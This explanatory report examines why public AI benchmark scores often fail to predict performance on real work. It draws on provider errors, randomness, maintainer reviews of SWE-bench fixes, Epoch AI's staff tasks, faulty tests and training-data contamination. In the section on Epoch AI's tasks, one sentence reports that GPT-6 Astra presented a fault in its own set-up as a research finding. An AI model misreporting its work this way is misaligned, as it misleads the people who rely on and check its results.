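None of these is a failure of reasoning, but they look like one in a final score. If a model would get 80% of questions right and the provider rejects one request in ten, counting the rejections as wrong answers lowers the score to 72%. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors this way, after up to three retries, to show how much the provider affected the score. For its published scores, it normally makes sure no errors remain. Other evaluators have different rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, marks tasks as incorrect when a model could not produce complete output.

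Providers were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than the more established Qwen3. New models often come with bugs that providers fix over the following weeks, just when people most want scores. The developer's own service is the natural reference, but it often offers weaker data security than other providers, so an evaluator with secret questions may not want to use it. The evaluator then has to try to reproduce a known score through another provider before trusting that provider with new tests. Epoch AI calls this laborious and costly, and one of the main reasons that evaluations of open models take so long.

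### Chance

A second run can give a different score even with every setting fixed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models and two scaffolds. The score for a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which should make a model's choices repeatable. An agent takes many steps, so a small difference early on can change the steps that follow.

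Most papers on agents report a single run per task. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A new method that appears to gain two or three points may therefore be no better than the old one, as Bjarnason and colleagues warn. They recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect an improvement of the expected size. More runs will not correct for a difference in memory limits or scaffolds, however, because such a difference shifts every run's score in the same direction.

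### Developers' own scores and independent runs

Developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond are reliable, even though there are many ways to change a score. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the results of its own runs. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
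|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences between developers' scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant, and the largest is 2.8 points. But the standard errors are two to three points, so an exaggeration in any one model's score would have to be roughly four to six points to be detected. Six of the seven developers that published their own score reported a higher one than Epoch AI did, and the average gap across all seven was about one point. That could be due to chance or to a slight tendency to choose favourable settings.

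One exception is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65%, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three percentage points. Epoch AI suspects that the evaluation settings differed, but it could not find the exact cause because people often publish scores without the prompt and temperature. GPQA Diamond is also one of the simplest benchmarks to run, since it needs no scaffold or computing environment, so agreement on it is weak evidence that published scores on agent benchmarks would hold up equally well.

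### One standard scaffold or each model's best

Anyone who tests agents has to decide whether to use the same scaffold for every model or the one that suits each model best. Epoch AI considers a simple shared scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually good enough for comparing models. An evaluator who wants to find out what the strongest models can do needs the leading products, such as Claude Code, but these take more engineering work and make results harder to reproduce. Adapting the scaffold to each model also tempts evaluators to keep adjusting it until the score goes up.

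Even a shared scaffold can favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so a scaffold that deletes it tests them under conditions they were not trained for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the argument in July was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the two companies' models were not tested with equivalent scaffolds.

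That headline compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the official leaderboard, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The games differ as well as the scaffold, so comparing 38.3% with 30.2% can't establish which model is better.

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by proposing to allow general settings that any customer can use and that the developer did not create for the benchmark. He would not allow scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Chollet acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the evaluator clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both scaffolds with separate labels.

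Which scaffold to use depends on what the score is for. Researchers testing a training method should keep the scaffold fixed, like every other condition. Someone assessing whether a model could do something dangerous needs the scaffold that it performs best with, because a low score with a poor one is falsely reassuring. A company choosing a model for an existing product may only need to test each candidate in that product's scaffold, with the same tools, memory limits and provider, to measure the combination its customers will use.

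## How well do public benchmark scores predict performance on real work?

A company that cannot try every model in its own product will start from public scores and assume that they transfer to its work. The scores may correctly predict which model will do the work best but still be misleading about how often any of them will do it acceptably. For example, if every model's score overstates its success rate on the company's work by the same amount, the ranking will be correct, but the company should not use the scores to decide whether a model is reliable enough.

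Testing either prediction takes more effort than running a benchmark, because people have to grade the work by the standards of the job.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems, is a good benchmark to check this way. An agent reads a bug report, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited program passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads each change before merging it into the official version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared these two standards in a study published in March 2026.

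METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the 500 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The changes came from five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from people. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

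METR used the human-written changes to check how consistent the reviewers were. All of these changes had once been good enough to merge, so perfectly consistent reviewers would have accepted them all, but these maintainers accepted 68%. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to an acceptable one, which suggests that many rejections were over details on which reviewers differ. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test score doesn't need this correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

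After the correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average (standard error 2.7). About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have met the projects' own standards for merging. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the size of the correction. The 68% baseline comes from 47 changes, which gives it a standard error of almost seven points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 81%. With a baseline of 55%, the average gap would shrink to about 16 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

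Other choices favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though a project would normally require them, and deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind. To check whether the benchmark's tests were rejecting good work, METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed them. These changes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution to only one of them.

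The models' scores still fell by roughly half when METR repeated the comparison with a lower bar, counting any test-passing change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable. This suggests that the drop wasn't just due to minor objections. Many rejections were about code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, but some changes broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported fault.

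The test scores also poorly reflected some differences between models. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same number of changes that passed the tests (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

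METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The models are now old, so the 24-point gap is a poor estimate for current agents. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study can't show whether the gap has since grown or closed.

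### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested much newer models on a wider range of work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported how AI performed on tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the set-up. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

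Epoch AI graded the models' work against a rubric of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements its output met, and 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

That does not mean the models could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch AI would have rejected each of these outputs or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Some items are much easier than others, and the models may have earned most of their points on the easy ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from when it designed a graphic, but its chart was too crowded to communicate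 much. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

A model can also have a high average score on a rubric and still fail often. Suppose that a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 97% of the time, independently of the others. It would score 97% on average, but its chance of meeting all 20 would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Real requirements aren't independent, since one bad decision can spoil several at once, but the point still holds. Someone also has to find the faults before fixing them, and a few are hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra presented a fault in its own set-up as a finding.

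In another respect, the 65% understates the models' ability. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The average therefore reflects work the models have not yet mastered rather than everything the staff do.

Hong (2026) describes a second round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch AI published in November. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. When analysing a data centre, though, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

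These results are a problem for anyone who chooses between leading models by their benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of it, but their scores on the staff tasks were 17 points apart. The October results had the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two tied on the staff tasks.

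However, the test has only 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so a single result that drops from 80% to 25% lowers the average by five points. All the tasks come from one research organisation, which has its own idea of good work. A 17-point gap is a strong reason for Epoch AI to prefer Fable 5.2, but a weaker one for an organisation that does different work, such as a law firm.

### One set of models, several success rates

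Even benchmarks that set out to measure paid work give very different impressions of how much of it AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Freelance projects such as web design and video editing |
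| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for models | Real projects from a freelancing site |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grader | Experts compare the output with a professional's | A model judge applies a rubric | Experts compare the output with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

On OpenAI's GDPval, experts considered GPT-5.2 Pro's work at least as good as a professional's in 74% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the other two benchmarks. Someone who had seen only GDPval might have expected AI to take over most office work within months, whereas the Remote Labor Index alone might have led them to dismiss AI.

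Part of the difference comes from the scaffolds. Brand and Burnham note that Remote Labor Index projects often require files from professional design programs, and that one of the scaffolds could not run programs such as Photoshop. They suspect that better scaffolds would raise scores on APEX-Agents and GDPval too. But the tasks also differ in length and content, so a single percentage could not describe performance on all of them.

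Epoch AI had earlier cited GDPval as an example of a benchmark on which models matched experts while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Those muted effects are limited evidence against the benchmark, because companies need time to adopt any tool and the economic response could be slow even if the scores were perfectly accurate. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to come with real usefulness, mainly in helping people with separate tasks. The benchmarks' tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could do a whole job.

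Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a project as automated if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the paid professional's. Human Progress quotes figures from the Center that put Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released less than eight months earlier. Some of the increase is due to better scaffolds. A 16.1% success rate is still low for a client deciding whether to replace a freelancer, but the increase is clear evidence that AI is getting better at this work.

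The success rate also depends on how good the work has to be. In a study by MIT's FutureTech lab, workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on tasks from a US government database of occupations, MIT Sloan reports. They used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant useful without any edits and 9 meant superior. By late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9 never exceeded 50%, according to Fortune (2026).

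This 65% matches Epoch AI's figure but measures something different. In the MIT study, about two-thirds of the outputs were usable without revision. In Epoch AI's results, the leading models' outputs met about two-thirds of the requirements on average, and none was usable without revision.

MIT Sloan reports that success rates fell by only six or seven points when tasks became ten times longer. The stricter standard seems to have made more difference than the extra length. Fortune therefore goes beyond the MIT data in concluding that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that involve several steps, creativity or precision.

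### What different benchmarks have in common

Scores on different benchmarks are related, which is one reason to believe that they carry information about more than the items themselves. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers often describe this pattern with a common factor, a single number for each model that accounts for much of the variation in its scores. In the simplest version,

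*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *g*ᵢ is the model's general strength. The term *a*ⱼ reflects how easy the benchmark is, *b*ⱼ is how strongly its scores respond to general strength, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. If the last term is small, a few benchmark scores are enough to estimate *g*ᵢ and to predict how the model will do on a benchmark that it has not taken. Several studies between 2023 and 2025 found a strong general factor of this kind, along with more specific abilities, as Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) note in *Gold vs. Translation*.

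Kearns argues, however, that the common factor largely reflects a model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values it learns in training), and so is not necessarily a general ability. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a statistical method that ignores size will find one dominant factor, which may then be labelled "ability". This factor can distinguish small models from large ones, but it is much less useful for showing what a particular benchmark measures.

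In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's size helps to predict its capabilities, which then predict its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns fitted this model and two existing methods to results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The new model fitted the scores better than an ordinary factor model, after allowing for the complexity of each, and had no dominant size factor. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

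This is evidence that benchmark scores contain information about separate capabilities, and that this information also applies to unfamiliar tests. But Kearns predicts only benchmark scores, and nobody had graded any of the models on real work. Kearns hopes that combining many imperfect benchmarks will give a reliable estimate of an ability, because their errors should average out. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to another, such as mistakes in the answer keys, but it can't remove an error they share, such as when ten coding benchmarks all leave code quality out of the score.

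Thellmann and colleagues tested how far rankings carry over from one benchmark to another. They gave 29 models MMLU questions that translation software had put into five Nordic and Baltic languages, and then gave the same models tests that people had written in those languages. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. With 29 models there are 406 pairs. Agreement was as high as 0.89 for tests that overlapped with the school and university subjects in MMLU, which means that the two tests disagreed on only about 22 pairs. For a test of facts about Sweden, it fell to 0.51, or about 100 pairs.

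Such figures overstate how well the benchmark predicts performance, because the 29 models ranged from fewer than 2 billion parameters to at least 70 billion, and almost any test can separate models that differ so much in size. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether the translated MMLU score improved a prediction that already accounted for size and proficiency in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons and perhaps in two more, but it added nothing significant in the seventh, the test of Swedish facts. That test was also the only one in which models had to write answers instead of choosing from a list, so the change of format may have mattered as much as the local content.

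The largest gain was for Skolprov, which takes its questions from the Swedish university entrance exam and from licensing exams for physicians, dentists and other health professionals. The translated MMLU score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on it. This shows that results on one exam help to predict results on another. Skolprov contains no patients' records, so the result is no evidence that a model with a good exam score can work with them. Large differences in benchmark scores often do show up in models' work, so it is too strong to say as a general rule that high scores do not predict real-world performance, a finding Thellmann and colleagues attribute to Alaa and others (2025).

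### Large and small differences between models

METR found one such difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model passed the tests far more often, and the maintainers accepted many more of its changes. Mantell and Stewart report another between closed models, which only their developers can distribute, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In Epoch AI's October test, the leading closed models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with these. Open-weight models also trail on benchmarks. On a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. A team choosing between last year's model and this year's, or between a small model and a large one, can learn a good deal from public scores.

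The ranking of the top models often depends on the test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index and set a record in mathematics. On software engineering benchmarks, it trailed Fable 5.1, 164 to 167. If the coding benchmarks were right, a company that used the overall index to choose a coding agent would have picked the wrong model.

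The order of the next two models also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, the reverse of their order on Epoch AI's staff tasks. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and is difficult by design. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark was released on 1 November.

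Astra's 2.9-point lead on GDPx may be due to chance. If graders mark each task as passed or failed, and the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because safety filters stopped both models from doing some tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues argue that rankings with and without those areas are both defensible, since a buyer is right to care about refusals, while a researcher who wants to measure intelligence may not care. Neither GDPx nor Epoch AI's test settles which model is better overall, though a chip designer would have some reason to start with one and a research group with the other.

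### Mathematics and other checkable work

In mathematics, benchmark scores and real achievements have risen together. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems run by Epoch AI. The best score on its fourth and hardest tier was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as Latent Space reports. The tests differed slightly, because Epoch AI had released a second version of the benchmark in June, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The revision is unlikely to account for much of a rise of more than 90 points.

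During the same period, AI also proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The rising FrontierMath scores were therefore a sign of what these systems could do for mathematics, and not just of skill at taking tests.

Even so, the scores were better at predicting that models would improve than how often they would succeed. A model that solves 97.6% of FrontierMath's hardest tier won't solve 97.6% of the open problems that mathematicians give it. Researchers choose which open problems to announce and rarely publish failed attempts, so the published successes don't reveal the success rate either.

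Benchmarks suit mathematics because answers are judged by similar standards in a test and in the profession. An answer or a proof is either correct or not, and a computer can often check it. Software tests, however, cover only part of what a maintainer wants from a change, and no automatic test can decide whether an experiment is worth running. The results on Epoch AI's staff tasks fit this pattern, since the models did better on clearly defined work than on work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

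The same limit applies to claims that AI has reached the level of human experts. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models with people on a scale derived from Epoch AI's index and found that leading models outperformed experts who had limited time. It restricts this claim to benchmark tasks with a definite answer, and plans to add harder tests that reflect the messiness of real work.

Most jobs contain both kinds of work. A mathematician also has to decide which problems are worth attention, and no benchmark has an answer key for that. At Epoch AI, making a basic chart was simple enough to hand to a model, but designing a graphic that readers would understand was not. A bank can therefore trust public scores more for a model that copies fees from a price list than for one that advises customers who are behind on a loan.

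## Why do public benchmark scores fail to carry over?

A benchmark, like the bank's work, usually mixes several kinds of task, in proportions that its makers chose or simply ended up with. This mix can make a score misleading even if every item is sound and no model has seen the answers.

### A different mix of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has *m* kinds of task. If *w*ₖ is the share of items of kind *k*, and *a*ₖ is a model's success rate on that kind, then

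score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*a*ₘ

Suppose model X succeeds at 90% of tasks of kind A, such as copying fees, but only 40% of kind B, such as advising customers. Model Y succeeds at 80% of kind A and 70% of kind B. If nine-tenths of a benchmark's tasks are kind A and the rest are kind B, X scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%.

| Share of kind A | Share of kind B | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
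| 90% | 10% | 85% | 79% |
| 30% | 70% | 55% | 73% |

The models are the same in both rows. X is ahead only when kind A makes up more than 75% of the tasks. If the benchmark has the first mix and the bank's work has the second, X's benchmark score overstates its performance on the bank's work by 30 points and Y's by only six, so the ranking reverses. The bank could recalculate the scores for its own mix of tasks if the benchmark's makers published a result for each kind, but not if they published only the total or if the benchmark had no tasks of kind B.

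In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the benchmark's 500 software problems. Nearly half come from one project, Django, which programmers use to build websites, and five of the 12 projects supply more than 80%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, new features 9% and reorganising existing code 4%. Engineers who helped select the problems estimated that an experienced programmer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for 52%, and more than four hours for only three problems. These estimates may be too low, since in one small check engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four problems estimated at under 15 minutes.

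The benchmark's focus on small repairs to Django is a side effect of how its makers chose the problems. They needed automatic tests to grade the answers, so they took only changes that had also altered a project's tests, and most such changes fix a small, isolated bug. Reviewers then removed problems with unclear descriptions. Both steps make grading easier, but they also exclude much of what programmers do, such as working out what a vague request means. A company that mostly designs new features in its own private code does a very different mix of work.

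Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, thinks people are too pessimistic about this problem. In a podcast, he argues that a model that does well on a benchmark will also do well on similar tasks, unless its developer has cheated by training on the test. A high score on GPQA Diamond should mean that the model can answer other self-contained science questions of that difficulty, and people are wrong to read more into it. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski mostly agrees, but points out that it is hard to say how similar a task has to be. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA's questions to have far larger effects on the economy than such models have had.

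The example of X and Y is consistent with both views. In it, the success rate on each kind of task carries over perfectly, and only the total is misleading. But a buyer rarely knows which kinds of task matter until a model has failed at one of them. The bank, for instance, may not realize that advising an angry customer is a different kind of task from advising a calm one.

### Weak links between the task and the ability

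A benchmark may also have little to do with the ability in its title. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that benchmark makers often leave that link unexamined. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out papers that did not introduce a relevant benchmark, which left 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 by hand. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what the paper claimed.

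Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer someone's question. About 41% used at least some tasks that researchers constructed, such as reading an invented conversation and saying what each speaker believes. An artificial task can still be useful, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of the employer who tests applicants with blocks, but someone has to show that the scores predict something. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the results with a more realistic setting.

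Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. For example, two benchmarks of harmlessness can rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake, because one may count a refusal as harmless and the other as a failure to help.

The choice of items causes a subtler problem. In 12% of the papers, all the items came from data that was easily available, a practice called convenience sampling, and another 27% relied on it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a model could handle the awkward numbers in a company's accounts, even though both tasks count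 as "mathematics".

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and a lead due to chance can't be expected to reappear elsewhere.

The percentages are approximate because the experts often had to use their judgement. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement between the first and second reviewers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about newer benchmarks that companies have published on their own websites. A benchmark can be good even if its paper omits the evidence, but a team that wants to use one of these benchmarks often has to find that evidence for itself.

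### Tests that reject good work

The history of SWE-bench shows how faulty problems can distort a benchmark's scores for years before anyone measures the effect. The original benchmark, released in 2023, had 2,294 problems, 850 of them from Django, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). Each problem pairs a bug reported to an open-source project with the change a programmer later made to fix it. The model must write its own fix without seeing the programmer's.

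The grader runs two groups of tests from the project. The first group failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, so it should show whether the fault is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so it should show whether the model has broken anything else. The model has to pass all the tests without seeing them. This makes grading easy and objective, but it relies on tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix, even though another fix might be just as good.

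OpenAI found many unfair problems in the original SWE-bench. In 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers judging each one independently, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon began to report scores on it with each model release.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

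In 49 of these, the tests were too strict and rejected working solutions. One problem is to change a tool called pylint so that it reads certain notes in a program's code when it draws diagrams. The original programmer wrote a new function for this, named "get_annotation". The tests load a function by that name, which the problem description never mentions. A working solution that gives the function any other name fails before the tests check what the code does.

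In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one programmer had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function with a single change. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the fault they had been told about and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

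If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest score for an honest and perfect programmer would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The real ceiling is uncertain because some of the flawed problems may be solvable. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might guess a function's name, especially if it has learned the project's naming conventions. Still, a model that scored 81% overall in early 2026 may have come much closer to 100% on the sound problems.

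The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and unfair problems are common among those that a good model fails. The 82 problems known to be faulty are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Few of the other 362 can have tests that reject every reasonable solution, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests that accept bad ones. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, after checking 40 problems that five leading systems all failed and judging 14 of them invalid. OpenAI's higher figure is better because its audit covered more problems with more reviewers.

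Faults like these matter more as models improve. A model that scores 50% fails 250 problems, and the 82 flawed ones can make up at most a third of those. A model that scores 80% fails only 100, and most of those may be flawed. Raising the score further is then largely a matter of guessing what the tests check for, which is of little use to a company whose own tests are different.

### Answers that models have already seen

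SWE-bench Verified is also contaminated, meaning that test items or their answers appear in models' training data. Its problems and the programmers' fixes have been on the public internet for years (half the problems were reported in 2020 or earlier), and AI developers train models on public code.

OpenAI noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting was probably added around Django 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from Django's release notes or something similar.

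OpenAI then tested for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to get them to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5 had the correct fix in front of it, so a separate model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce details of some problems:

- Given part of one sentence from a description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix.
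- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it came from.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to recite parts of the description and the fix.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It does not show how many points they gained, because a model may remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, mainly because they knew details that the tests required and the description omitted. Contamination and faulty tests therefore make each other worse, since a model that remembers the original fix also knows unstated details such as the name of the function.

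Later scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, or about 470 of 500 problems. Even if it solved all 418 problems without a known fault, it must have passed about 50 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered the fixes or been good at predicting what a project's programmers would do. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the newer model's capabilities, the improvement remained after strict filtering for contamination, though a filter can only remove the memorised problems that it detects. The newer model is probably a better programmer, but contamination may have raised both scores.

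### The replacement for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro. It had tested for contamination and found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the newer benchmark, which Scale AI released. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses only Python.

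The best score on those 731 tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter checked every task and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so any broken tasks it missed would raise the figure.

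Some tasks were too strict, like the pylint problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description called for one space but whose hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other descriptions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI also found tests with low coverage, which check too little and let incomplete work pass. For example, if a task is to make an online shop accept bank transfers as well as cards, but the tests only cover card payments, a program that still rejects transfers would pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Low coverage is harder to notice than a strict test, because nobody complains about a pass. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a blog post by jonathanpgabor, describes a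 similar fault in a programming benchmark whose makers included olympiad medallists. They had not used the test cases from the problems' original contest site, and the cases in their public test set let some wrong solutions through. Low coverage also helps explain METR's finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

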